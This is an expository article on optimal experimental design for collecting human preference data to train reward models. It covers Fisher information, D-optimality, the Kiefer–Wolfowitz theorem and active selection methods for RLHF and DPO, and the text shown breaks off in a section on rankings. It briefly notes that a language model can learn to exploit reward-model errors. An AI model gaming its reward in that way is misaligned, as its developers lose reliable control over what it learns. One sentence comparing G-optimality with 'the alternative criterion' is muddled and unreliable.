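# Optimal experimental design for preference data beyond binary comparisons

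## What does it mean to design preference data collection?

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which observations to make. The experimenter models how the data will arise, works out how precisely each possible set of observations would determine the model's unknown parameters, and picks the best set the budget allows. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the subject to the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century and dates many of its core ideas to the middle of that century.

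Preference data are a newer application of experimental design. They are records of people judging which of several AI outputs is better. Developers buy them to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. A developer with a fixed labelling budget has to decide which outputs to show people and what kind of feedback to ask for.

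### Why developers buy labels, and what they pay

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the basic reason for collecting preferences is that nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. He adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey the usual procedure from a statistician's point of view in a work of the same title. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers written by people. They then show people pairs of the model's outputs, record which ones they choose and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high reward. Errors in the reward model matter a good deal because the language model can learn to exploit them. A later method, direct preference optimisation,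 skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It keeps the same statistical model of how people choose, so the problem of which comparisons to collect is much the same.

Prices for human-labelled data vary. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that one example costs $1.30 to $1.55 in labour alone, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on that dataset, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and labelling 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000.

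Language models can also supply labels, at much lower cost than people. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic example at one or two cents, including generating the conversation. They trained three open models on human or synthetic data at matched budgets from $100 to $1,000, and human data never gave better results. Two of the three models passed their synthetic peak on helpfulness only with $13,000 of human data, and none did on summarisation. This is a serious argument against buying human labels in bulk. Its implications for buying them selectively are less clear, because the experiments compared sources of labels and did not vary the choice of queries (and a language model judged the final win rates). *Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some support for selective buying. Human effort touched only a couple of percent of its final training pool, but its developers credit that effort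 with most of the gain in performance. Careful selection should be useful when labels are expensive and few.

### What there is to choose

A preference query is one question put to a person. It consists of a set of items (here, answers to a prompt) and a response format, which is the kind of reply the person may give. The developer can vary the prompts, the answers shown for each prompt, and the response format.

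The choice of answers is limited in practice. Developers generally want the answers to come from the model they are training or a closely related one, because different models write differently, so the candidates form a finite pool that someone has to generate first. Response formats vary more widely than the standard choice between two answers. Lambert describes ratings of single answers from 1 to 5, a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", an eight-point scale with no tie, and public comparison sites with a tie button. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once and record which one the user selects. When training the reward model, though, developers have often reduced these responses to a binary preference, which discards any information about how strong the preference was.

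The survey by Liu and colleagues adds the choice of annotator, since some people answer more consistently than others. Most work on design treats annotators as interchangeable.

Timing also constrains the design. Vendors deliver data in weekly batches, and in fields such as mathematics and coding a developer must book annotators weeks ahead. This favours designs that a developer can compute in advance over ones in which each question depends on the previous answer. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, say that one advantage of their method is that no part of it depends on the replies. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compromise by selecting queries in batches, so that several people can answer in parallel.

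### A model of the answers

To compare queries before asking them, one needs a model linking the unknown reward to the replies. The standard one begins by describing each answer by a vector x of d numbers, its features. For a language model these are usually internal activations at the end of the text; Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. The reward is then linear,

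r(x) = xᵀθ,

where θ is a vector of d unknown weights. Learning the reward means estimating θ.

A toy case with d = 2 is enough to show most of what follows. Suppose the first feature records whether an answer cites a source and the second whether it addresses the question. Answer A does both, B addresses the question without a source, and C does neither:

A = (1,1), B = (0,1), C = (0,0).

Their rewards are θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂ and 0.

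People do not always choose the answer with the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, makes the choice random. If z = x_i − x_j is the feature difference between two answers, then

P(i beats j) = σ(zᵀθ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. A reward difference of 1 raises it to about 0.73, and a difference of 3 to about 0.95. The formula depends only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the toy case, the difference vectors are AB = (1,0), BC = (0,1) and AC = (1,1).

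The next step is to estimate θ. The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability that the model assigns, under that value, to the replies people gave. If the replies are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor per reply, and in practice we use its logarithm, which is a sum. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that maximizes this sum. For Bradley–Terry data, this is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note.

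Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 prefer A. The likelihood peaks where σ(θ₁) = 0.73, at θ₁ ≈ 0.99. The replies give no information about θ₂, because both answers address the question, so θ₂ cancels from the difference and the likelihood is flat in that direction. A thousand more comparisons of A with B would not help. This is the simplest form of the design problem, and we could have seen it before collecting any replies.

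The linear model is an approximation. In practice, training a reward model adjusts all the layers of a network, so the features change while the weights are being learnt. Liu and colleagues caution that no one has fully studied how good such local approximations are. Different annotators may also have different θ. Still, the linear model is tractable, and nearly all the theory of preference design uses it.

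### Fisher information

Before any data are collected, we can use Fisher information to measure how sharply peaked the likelihood should be in expectation. For one query, we calculate it as follows.

1. Write the log-likelihood of a possible reply as a function of θ.
2. Take its gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each weight. For a binary reply y (1 if the first answer wins, 0 otherwise) with win probability p, the gradient is (y − p)z.
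3. Multiply the gradient by its own transpose, which gives a d × d matrix, and average over the replies the model predicts.

The result is the Fisher information matrix of the query. For a binary reply, it is zzᵀ multiplied by p(1−p), a factor that shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. If the person instead reports a number for how much better the first answer is, and that number equals zᵀθ plus noise of variance s², the matrix is zzᵀ/s².

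The information matrix for a dataset of independent queries is the sum of the matrices for the individual queries, which makes planning practical. In large samples, the inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance matrix of the maximum likelihood estimate. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than the inverse gives. In the example of 100 comparisons between A and B, the information about θ₁ is about 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7, so the standard error is 1/√19.7, or roughly 0.23. The entries for θ₂ are all zero, so the full matrix has no inverse.

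For a numerical report, as in any linear model with Gaussian noise, the matrix does not depend on θ. Huan and colleagues remark that this makes criteria much simpler to construct, because an experimenter can find the best design without first guessing θ. The rest of the theory is easiest to explain in this case. Numerical reports are also a real response format. *Optimal designs for third-order interactions in paired comparison experiments* (Nyarko, 2019) treats replies on a seven-point scale this way, from 3 for a strong preference one way to −3 for a strong preference the other way.

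### Designs and three ways to score them

A design is a rule for dividing the labelling budget among the possible queries. Formally it is a set of weights w_q, none negative and summing to one, with w_q the share of the budget that goes to query q. If the noise has the same variance for every query, that variance drops out of any comparison between designs, and the information per label is

M(w) = Σ w_q z_q z_qᵀ.

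Shares need not correspond to whole numbers of labels. Allowing fractions turns an awkward counting problem into a smooth one. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, point out that rounding these fractions to N whole observations changes the result only by a factor that approaches one at rate 1/N.

Each design gives a matrix, and matrices have no natural order from worse to better. To compare designs, we have to reduce each matrix to a single number, and how we do this depends on what the data will be used for. Kiefer labelled the possible criteria with letters, and three of them matter here.

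D-optimality maximises the determinant of M. The confidence region for θ is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of this determinant, so a D-optimal design makes the region as small as possible. A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the estimated weights in θ. G-optimality minimises the largest variance of the predicted reward difference over all candidate queries. For a query with feature difference z, this variance is proportional to zᵀM⁻¹z.

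D-optimality is the most common choice, partly for practical reasons. The logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the weights, so any local optimum is also a global one. Repetition also brings diminishing returns. If Λ is the information collected so far, one more query with unit noise in direction z multiplies the determinant by 1 + zᵀΛ⁻¹z, as the Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* derives, and this gain is small when earlier queries have already covered that direction. The D-optimal design also stays the same if one describes the answers by a different but equivalent set of features, unlike the A-optimal design, which generally changes. This is useful for a reward model because the individual coordinates of a network's activations have no particular meaning, so there is no reason to care about the variance of the weight on any one of them.

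G-optimality and the alternative criterion are equally good, even though the goal of estimating reward differences accurately seems to favor G-optimality.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that for a linear model with d unknown parameters and equal noise, three statements about a design w are equivalent:

- w maximises det M(w), so it is D-optimal.
- w minimises the largest value of zᵀM(w)⁻¹z over the candidate queries, so it is G-optimal.
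- The largest value of zᵀM(w)⁻¹z is exactly d.

The proof shows where d comes from. For any design with an invertible M, the weighted average of the prediction variance over the design's own queries is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d. The maximum is at least the average, so no design can have a worst prediction variance below d. If a small fraction of a D-optimal design's budget is shifted towards a query z, the logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate zᵀM⁻¹z − d. This rate cannot be positive, because the determinant is already at its maximum, so zᵀM⁻¹z is at most d for every candidate z. The worst prediction variance of a D-optimal design is therefore exactly d. Conversely, a design whose worst prediction variance is d is D-optimal, because no small shift can raise the log determinant and, by concavity, no large shift can either.

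The design that shrinks the overall region of uncertainty the most also has the smallest worst-case prediction variance. Under this design, that variance equals the number of unknown weights times the noise variance, divided by the number of labels. A developer with 4,096 features and a noise variance of 1 would need about 41,000 well-chosen labels to bring the variance of every candidate reward difference down to 0.1 or less.

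The third statement is the useful one in practice because checking it takes only one number per candidate query, whereas proving directly that no other design has a larger determinant means searching over all designs. If every number is at most d, the design is optimal. If a query's number exceeds d, the design gives that query too little of the budget, and moving more towards it will improve the design. In current work on language models, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses the theorem to show that a suitable distribution over answers exists.

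If an optimal design uses exactly d distinct queries, it splits the budget equally among them. There is always an optimal design with at most d(d+1)/2 distinct queries, however many candidates there are. With two features (d = 2), that limit is three.

### The three answers, worked through

Return to A, B and C, and suppose that people report numerical differences with equal noise. There are three possible queries. With shares w_AB, w_BC and w_AC the information matrix has w_AB + w_AC and w_BC + w_AC on its diagonal and w_AC in both other places, so

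det M = w_AB·w_BC + w_AB·w_AC + w_BC·w_AC.

The expression above is symmetric in the three shares and is largest when each comparison gets one third of the budget, which gives a determinant of 1/3. Asking only about AB and BC, with half the budget on each, gives 1/4. That plan seems obvious because each comparison isolates one feature, and the reward difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences.

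The theorem confirms this. For equal shares, M has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it, and M⁻¹ has 2 on the diagonal and −1 off it. The prediction variance zᵀM⁻¹z is 2 for AB, 2 for BC and 2 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 for AC. All three equal d, so no other division of the budget can do better. For the plan without AC, M⁻¹ has 2 on the diagonal and 0 off it. The variance is then 2 for AB and BC but 4 for AC, which shows that AC is the neglected query.

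| Design | Share on AB | Share on BC | Share on AC | det M | Variance for AB, BC, AC | Trace of M⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB and BC only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.250 | 2, 2, 4 | 4 |
| Equal thirds (D- and G-optimal) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 |
| A-optimal | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.155 | 0.309 | 1.87, 1.87, 2.73 | 3.73 |

The first two rows show that moving a third of the labels to AC halves the variance for that pair and leaves the variance for AB and BC unchanged, even though each of those pairs now receives fewer labels. With 300 labels and unit noise, the first plan uses 150 on AB and estimates its difference with variance 1/150. The optimal design uses only 100 on AB, so the direct answers give a variance of 1/100. Subtracting the BC average from the AC average gives a second, independent estimate of the same difference, with variance 2/100. Combining the two estimates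 gives a variance of 1/150 again.

The A-optimal row depends on which differences we use to describe the answers. The design gives AC a small share because the A-optimality criterion counts only the variances of θ₁ and θ₂, the differences for AB and BC. If we described the same answers by the differences for AC and BC, the A-optimal design would give AB the small share instead. Equal thirds is D-optimal under either description.

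When d = 2, the determinant grows with the square of the number of labels, so the plan without AC needs about 346 labels to match what the optimal design achieves with 300. That is a useful saving of 13%, but far below the 80% of annotation cost that *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* mentions as possible. Savings depend on how lopsided the pool of candidates is. Mukherjee and colleagues construct a case with L questions, two answers to each, and a person who rates both. One feature appears in only one answer to one question, and the other questions all repeat one another. Uniform sampling puts 1/L of the labels on the question that matters for that feature, whereas the D-optimal design puts half of them there. With 1,000 questions, uniform sampling therefore needs 500 times as many labels to learn that one weight equally well. Real pools of prompts presumably fall somewhere between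 these two cases.

### Where the response format enters

These numbers all depend on what people are asked to do. If they instead rate the same three answers one at a time, on a numerical scale with a known zero, the relevant vectors are the answers' features rather than the differences between them. C has features (0,0), so its rating carries no information about θ, and the D-optimal design divides the budget equally between A and B. If the zero is unknown, it becomes a third parameter, which ratings of C estimate directly, and the best design again divides the budget into equal thirds.

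Other formats change the information matrix in other ways, and with it the best queries. For binary choices, the matrix contains the factor p(1−p), which depends on the unknown θ. Nyarko notes that designs for numerical comparisons carry over to the Bradley–Terry model if every choice is equally likely to go either way. The factor is then 1/4 for every pair, and multiplying an information matrix by a constant does not change the optimal design, a property that *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) uses repeatedly. Once some answers are clearly better than others, the factor differs from pair to pair, and an equal split among the three pairs may no longer be best. The multinomial logit model is usually used when people pick the best of several answers, and the Plackett–Luce model when they give full rankings, which it treats as a series of such picks.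 Ties, coarse ratings and degrees of preference call for ordinal models, in which cut-off points along the reward scale separate the possible replies. If people rank A, B and C together, a single query covers all three pairs, and the developer only has to decide whether a ranking is worth what it costs.

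## How are comparisons chosen when the answer is binary?

The theory for numerical reports needs one change to cover binary choices. How much a binary reply reveals depends on how predictable it is, and so on the weights θ that the developer wants to learn.

### The binary information matrix

The log-likelihood of a binary reply y is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), with p = σ(zᵀθ). Because the slope of the logistic function is always p(1−p), its gradient reduces to the simple form (y − p)z. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose gives (y − p)²zzᵀ. The average of (y − p)² over the two possible replies is the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability p, namely p(1−p). For a design with shares w_q, the information per label is therefore

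M(w, θ) = Σ w_q p_q(1 − p_q) z_q z_qᵀ.

The factor p(1−p) is the outcome weight. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.20 when p = 0.73, 0.105 when p = 0.88, and 0.018 when p = 0.98.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, draw two requirements from this formula. The two answers should lie far apart in feature space, and the reply should be hard to predict. They compare a query with an obvious winner to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which an observer learns little about either player's ability. The requirements often conflict, because moving two answers apart in a direction that affects reward also makes the reply easier to predict.

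The outcome weight p(1−p) can also be read as an inverse noise variance, since a binary reply carries as much information as a numerical report with noise variance 1/(p(1−p)). This variance is 4 for an even contest and about 57 when p = 0.982. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem still applies if we replace each z by √(p(1−p))·z, so a design is D-optimal if p(1−p)zᵀM⁻¹z is at most d for every candidate query. Since p depends on θ, passing this check proves only that a design is locally optimal, meaning optimal for one assumed value of θ.

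### The best pair when there is one feature

Suppose that answers differ in a single feature with weight θ, and that the pool contains pairs at every distance. Write x = θz for the reward difference. The information in one reply is z²p(1−p), or x²p(1−p)/θ². Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives 2/x + 1 − 2p = 0. Because 2p − 1 = tanh(x/2), the best reward difference satisfies

x · tanh(x/2) = 2,

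which gives x ≈ 2.40 and p ≈ 0.92. In the most informative comparison, the better answer wins about eleven times in twelve.

| Reward difference x | Win probability p | Outcome weight | Information, x²p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.40 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.089 |

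The curve is fairly flat around its peak. A pair with a difference of 2 is 96% as informative as the best one, so a rough guess at θ is good enough here. But a difference of 1 gives less than half the maximum information, and a difference of 6 gives about a fifth.

With numerical reports, the information would be z², and the most distant pair would always be best. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) draws the same contrast for ordinary regression on one variable. The D-optimal design for a linear model puts half its weight at each end of the available range, while the design for a logistic model uses points inside the ends if the range is wide enough.

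Two common selection rules use only the predicted reply. Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted p is closest to one half, and maximum-difference sampling picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Shen and colleagues attribute the use of both rules with language models to *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). In the one-feature case, entropy sampling picks the top row of the table, where the answers are nearly identical and people's choices reveal almost nothing about θ. Maximum-difference sampling picks the bottom row. It is meant to find high-reward answers rather than to estimate the reward function, and Shen and colleagues accept that this may suit a developer who mainly cares about the best outputs.

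### The three answers with binary replies

In the running example, A cites a source and addresses the question, B only addresses the question, and C does neither. Let θ = (2,2), so their rewards are 4, 2 and 0. A beats B with probability 0.88, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.98. The outcome weights for these three comparisons, in the same order, are about 0.105, 0.105 and 0.018.

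The determinant has the same form as before, with each share multiplied by its outcome weight:

det M = 0.0110·w_AB·w_BC + 0.00185·(w_AB + w_BC)·w_AC.

When answers are binary, the best design splits the budget equally between AB and BC, with none for AC. With numerical reports, this design was the worse of the two.

| Design | det M | Variance for AB, BC, AC (one label) |
|---|---|---|
| AB and BC, half each (D-optimal at θ = (2,2)) | 0.00276 | 19.0, 19.0, 38.1 |
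| Equal thirds (unweighted determinant rule) | 0.00164 | 25.0, 25.0, 42.8 |

Multiplying AC's variance of 38.1 by its outcome weight gives 0.67, well under the limit of d = 2. This confirms the result, since shifting labels to AC would lower the determinant. The equal split is worse even for estimating the difference between A and C. People nearly always prefer A to C, so their replies would be almost the same whether the reward gap were 4 or 5. Adding the estimates of the two smaller gaps is more precise.

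The unweighted determinant rule gives the equal split. It maximises the determinant of Σzzᵀ, also written det(XᵀX), as if replies were numerical. Its loss is usually measured by D-efficiency, the ratio of the two determinants raised to the power 1/d. Here the D-efficiency is (0.00164/0.00276)^(1/2), or about 77%, so the unweighted rule needs roughly 390 labels to match the precision of the D-optimal design with 300.

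The strength of the preferences determines whether AC is worth asking about. If both weights equal t, the equal split is exactly right at t = 0. The share for AC shrinks as t grows and reaches zero at t ≈ 1.06, where A beats B about 74% of the time. Preferences of this strength are not extreme, so the difference between the rules is likely to matter in ordinary data.

Comparing two equally good answers can be worthwhile when their features differ. Suppose a fourth answer, E = (1,0), cites a source but doesn't address the question. Its reward is 2, the same as B's, so the two are equally likely to be preferred, but they differ in both features. The D-optimal design now gives 44% of the labels to E against B and 28% to each of the two single-feature differences. It needs about 39% fewer labels than the best design without E. Entropy sampling would put every label on E against B, which would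 give information only about θ₁ − θ₂. Maximum-difference sampling would put every label on AC, which would give information only about θ₁ + θ₂. In both cases, the determinant of the information matrix is zero.

*A note on locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (2019) gives a continuous version of the three-answer result for a logistic model with two features and no intercept, which is the Bradley–Terry case. If the feature differences can take any non-negative values and both weights are positive, an equal split between two queries is locally D-optimal. Each query changes only one feature, by enough to create a reward difference of 2.40. The restriction to non-negative differences is important because it excludes pairs such as E and B, in which one answer is better in one respect and worse in another, and such pairs are common in real pools.

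### Applying the rule to a neural reward model

A neural reward model has no fixed list of features in which reward is linear, so Shen and colleagues use the network's last hidden layer as the feature vector. The final layer takes a weighted sum of these features, so if the earlier layers stay fixed, fitting the final weights is again a logistic regression. Their network took language model embeddings as input and had three hidden layers of 64 units. This gives d = 64, which is small enough to compute determinants quickly. They retrained the whole network after each batch of labels, which changed the features as well as the weights each round.

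The outcome weight depends on p, which Shen and colleagues estimate as p̂ using the previous round's reward model. They score a batch by the determinant of the sum of p̂(1−p̂)zzᵀ over its pairs. They also test a past-aware version, which first adds the information from all earlier batches, so directions those batches covered count for less. They prefer D-optimality to A-optimality because it avoids inverting a matrix, and to G-optimality because it does not require a list of the predictions that matter.

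Finding the best batch exactly is not feasible. There are far too many ways to choose 500 pairs from 20,000, so they use an approximation:

1. Give every candidate pair a weight of 1, as if people were going to label the whole pool.
2. Calculate how fast the determinant would fall if the weight on each pair were reduced slightly.
3. Keep the pairs with the steepest fall.

For the determinant, the slope in step 2 is proportional to p̂(1−p̂)zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the information in the whole pool. This is the same quantity as in the optimality check above. With one copy of each pair from the three-answer example, the scores are 0.87 for AB and BC and 0.25 for AC, so the approximation correctly drops AC.

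But the shortcut gives near-identical pairs near-identical scores, so it tends to take all of them or none, whereas a method that adds pairs one at a time could take one and then choose dissimilar pairs. The shortcut also estimates the effect of removing one pair from the full pool, even though the developer will discard almost all the pairs.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, using embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. The rules included their two D-optimal versions, entropy sampling, maximum-difference sampling, the unweighted determinant rule, a Bayesian rule called BatchBALD, and a coreset rule, which looks for a small subset that gives nearly the same fitted model as the full data. They credit the unweighted determinant rule to Mukherjee and colleagues, whose Dope algorithm applies it to ranked lists. In each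 round they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, formed 20,000 candidate pairs and had each rule select from 125 to 1,000 of them. Existing reward models took the place of human annotators. Shen and colleagues then measured how well each new reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

Both D-optimal versions beat all the other rules, including the unweighted one, on both datasets, and their results varied less across the five repeated runs. The paper presents the results as learning curves and does not quantify the gap. A small two-dimensional simulation suggests why the D-optimal versions did better. The unweighted rule picked varied pairs without regard to how predictable the replies were, and entropy sampling stayed among points of similar reward. The D-optimal rule also picked varied pairs, but often compared many points with a single anchor.

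The D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches, which meant more frequent retraining. For the other rules, batch size had no clear effect. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so the extra work of using small batches is mostly in organising the annotators. Doubling the number of candidate prompts or the width of the network made little difference.

Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. This usually improved every rule, and it helped entropy sampling most. The toy case suggests this may be because a wider pool contains more pairs that are close in reward but far apart in features. Such comparisons make sense only if rewards for different prompts share one scale, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption.

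This result holds across three models and two datasets, which is good evidence for including the outcome weight. But the annotators were reward models, each of which assigns every answer a single number, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The advantage might be smaller with people who disagree with one another or who find two very different answers hard to compare.

### Why some designs leave out the outcome weight

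*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes D-optimal design as particularly popular for collecting preferences. However, several methods called D-optimal use the unweighted matrix Σzzᵀ. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that designs built on this matrix are not guaranteed to be optimal. It uses the true Fisher information instead, and chooses the annotator along with the query.

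The main advantage of the unweighted rule is that it requires no estimate of θ, so a developer can choose every query before collecting any answers. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and computes the design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which starts with some division of the budget and repeatedly moves a fraction of it to the query with the largest zᵀM⁻¹z. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the algorithm can stop when that value is close to d. The developer then sends out the chosen pairs in one batch, repeating pairs according to their shares of the budget, and fits the reward model once.

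Scheid and colleagues judge a design by the reward lost when the fitted model picks an answer, measured on the prompt where this loss is largest. They prove that with T labels the loss is at most of order d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can improve on the order d/√T in the worst case. This guarantee ignores constant factors, so it is compatible with the 77% efficiency in the toy case. The proof assumes that feature vectors and θ have length at most 1, so reward differences cannot exceed 2 and every outcome weight lies between 0.105 and 0.25.

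If the outcome weights in a pool lie between c_min and c_max, the D-efficiency of the unweighted design is at least c_min/c_max. This guaranteed minimum is 42% under the assumptions of Scheid and colleagues, but drops to 7% if reward differences can reach 4. Actual losses may be much smaller, as in the toy case, but the bound shows that the unweighted rule is safest when no answer in the pool is much better than another.

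The theorem is also of limited use for setting a budget. Both bounds require at least d² labels, or about 17 million for a model with 4,096 features, and their constants differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The theorem also requires the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that if sets of answers arrive one at a time and an adversary can choose them, no method can guarantee that the loss shrinks to zero.

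Another reason to leave out the weight is computational. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues learn rewards from comparisons of trajectories, which are an agent's sequences of states and actions. Their algorithm gathers candidate pairs until the determinant has grown by a set factor, then selects among them greedily, each time adding the pair that most increases log det(Σzzᵀ). It stops when the chosen pairs reach the determinant that labelling every candidate once would give, which can happen well before the budget runs out.

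The greedy method works because of diminishing returns, meaning that a pair never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one inside it. A standard theorem on such problems guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain in the log determinant. The guarantee is weaker for the determinant itself. If the best batch multiplied the determinant by a million, the greedy batch would be guaranteed to multiply it by at least about 6,000.

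Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the unweighted matrix because each new comparison changes it and its inverse by a simple formula, whereas the weighted matrix changes every time the estimate of θ does. Leaving out the weights enlarges their confidence region by a factor of √κ, where κ is one over the smallest possible outcome weight (about 57 if reward differences can reach 4). They note that using the weights removes this factor from the confidence region but that it returns in the bound on regret, the reward lost during learning. In their experiment, an agent balanced a pole on a cart, with preferences simulated from the task's true reward. The version with optimal design reached the highest performance and used far fewer queries than the versions without it. The experiment did not include a weighted design, so it supports selecting queries but does not show whether the selection should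 use the weights.

Greedy selection can take a lot of computation because there are so many pairs. A pool of N answers contains N(N−1)/2 of them, and a naive method recomputes zᵀA⁻¹z for every pair at every step, where A is the information matrix so far. In *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019) make this much faster by using the fact that every z is the difference between two answers' feature vectors. They first factor A⁻¹ as UᵀU and multiply each answer's feature vector by U. The score of a pair is then the squared distance between its two transformed vectors.

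A second shortcut avoids recomputing even these distances. After choosing a pair z*, the algorithm forms the vector

v = A⁻¹z* / √(1 + z*ᵀA⁻¹z*)

and calculates one number, vᵀx_i, for each item. The new score of each pair is its old score minus (vᵀx_i − vᵀx_j)². Each update therefore takes a few operations on single numbers, however many features there are. Guo and colleagues also use "lazy" evaluation: scores can only fall, so an old score is an upper limit, and the algorithm need not recompute a pair whose old score is already below the current best. On a synthetic dataset of 15,000 items with 400 features and more than 100 million pairs, the fastest version took under an hour. The naive method would have taken more than ten days.

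Guo and colleagues used the unweighted matrix as a linear approximation to the logistic one, but their shortcuts also work with outcome weights. If the predictions stay fixed while the algorithm chooses a batch, it only has to multiply each pair's score by p̂(1−p̂) and scale the chosen vector accordingly. It needs to rebuild the matrix only after the reward model is refitted. Developers who work in batches therefore have little computational reason to ignore the weights.

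Their prediction experiments, on four datasets of recorded comparisons covering medical images, sushi and films, also show that the unweighted rule can do well. Selecting by the unweighted determinant generally beat random selection, and entropy sampling predicted worse. A rule based on Fisher information was sometimes more accurate but 100 to 1,000 times slower. On one film dataset with only ten features, the advantage over random selection disappeared once the batch reached about 100 comparisons, presumably because random pairs had by then covered all ten directions well enough.

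### Direct preference optimisation

The same mathematics applies to direct preference optimisation, where the implied reward of an answer depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than a reference model, usually the model before preference training. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the language model as linear in its last-layer features. The probability that the first answer wins is then

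p = σ(β(zᵀθ − b)),

where b is the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities under the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from that model. The information matrix is the sum of β²p(1−p)zzᵀ.

The offset b changes which replies count as uncertain. Before training, the model equals the reference, so p is one half for every pair and the weighted and unweighted rules agree. As the model learns, the two rules start to differ, because the weighted rule gives less weight to pairs on which the model has moved far from the reference.

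Kveton and colleagues select pairs greedily in two settings. Their first algorithm, ADPO, collects labels as it runs, updating its estimate of θ. The second, ADPO+, starts with a dataset that people have already labelled, estimates θ from all of it and then selects a subset for training, so it saves computing time but not labelling. To keep selection fast, both algorithms evaluate only 256 random candidates at each step, and ADPO re-estimates θ only when the number of labels has doubled. Neither uses a prompt twice. Kveton and colleagues prove that, for both algorithms, the largest error in the predicted log-odds shrinks at a rate of d/√n with n labels, up to logarithmic factors, if the pool is varied enough.

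Their experiments compare the weighted rule with APO, an earlier algorithm that leaves out the outcome weight. The first tests used simulated preferences built from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 384 features and 65,536 candidate pairs. On CIFAR-10, ADPO+ needed fewer than 16,384 pairs to match APO's largest error at 32,768 pairs, and fewer than 8,192 to match that of random selection. A developer would save fewer labels than these figures suggest, because ADPO+ had already used every label to estimate θ. ADPO, which did not have this advantage, was never worse than APO on the largest error and beat it on all three measures at larger sample sizes.

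The results with language models were weaker. Kveton and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from the Nectar preference dataset and trained Llama-3.2 3B and Phi-3. ADPO+ was clearly best at giving preferred answers a wide margin and high probability, and ADPO was among the best three methods at larger sample sizes. Accuracy, the share of pairs the model ordered correctly, showed no clear pattern. Kveton and colleagues suggest that many of the paired answers were similar in quality, so small changes in the model could reverse their order. There were also only a few thousand labels for 4,096 features, too few to estimate every direction well. Another possible explanation is that a D-optimal design is meant to estimate all reward differences precisely, while accuracy depends only on their signs. Some critics object that the determinant does not account for this decision boundary.

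The assumption of fixed, linear features may also matter. *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) replaces it with a selection rule for non-linear rewards and uses the language model being trained as the reward model, so the choice of queries depends on the model that will learn from them. Lin and colleagues report better results than existing selection methods across several models and preference datasets.

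## How much information is in a ranking or a best-of-several choice?

A person who has read several answers can pick the best one, as users of image generators do, or rank them all. Picking the best of five answers implies four pairwise comparisons, and ranking all five implies ten. These comparisons overlap, so a developer who counts the ranking as ten labels will overestimate its value by almost a factor of two.

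### Models for picking and ranking

The multinomial logit model extends the Bradley–Terry model from two answers to K. The probability that a person picks answer i as the best of a set is

p_i = exp(x_iᵀθ) / Σ_j exp(x_jᵀθ),

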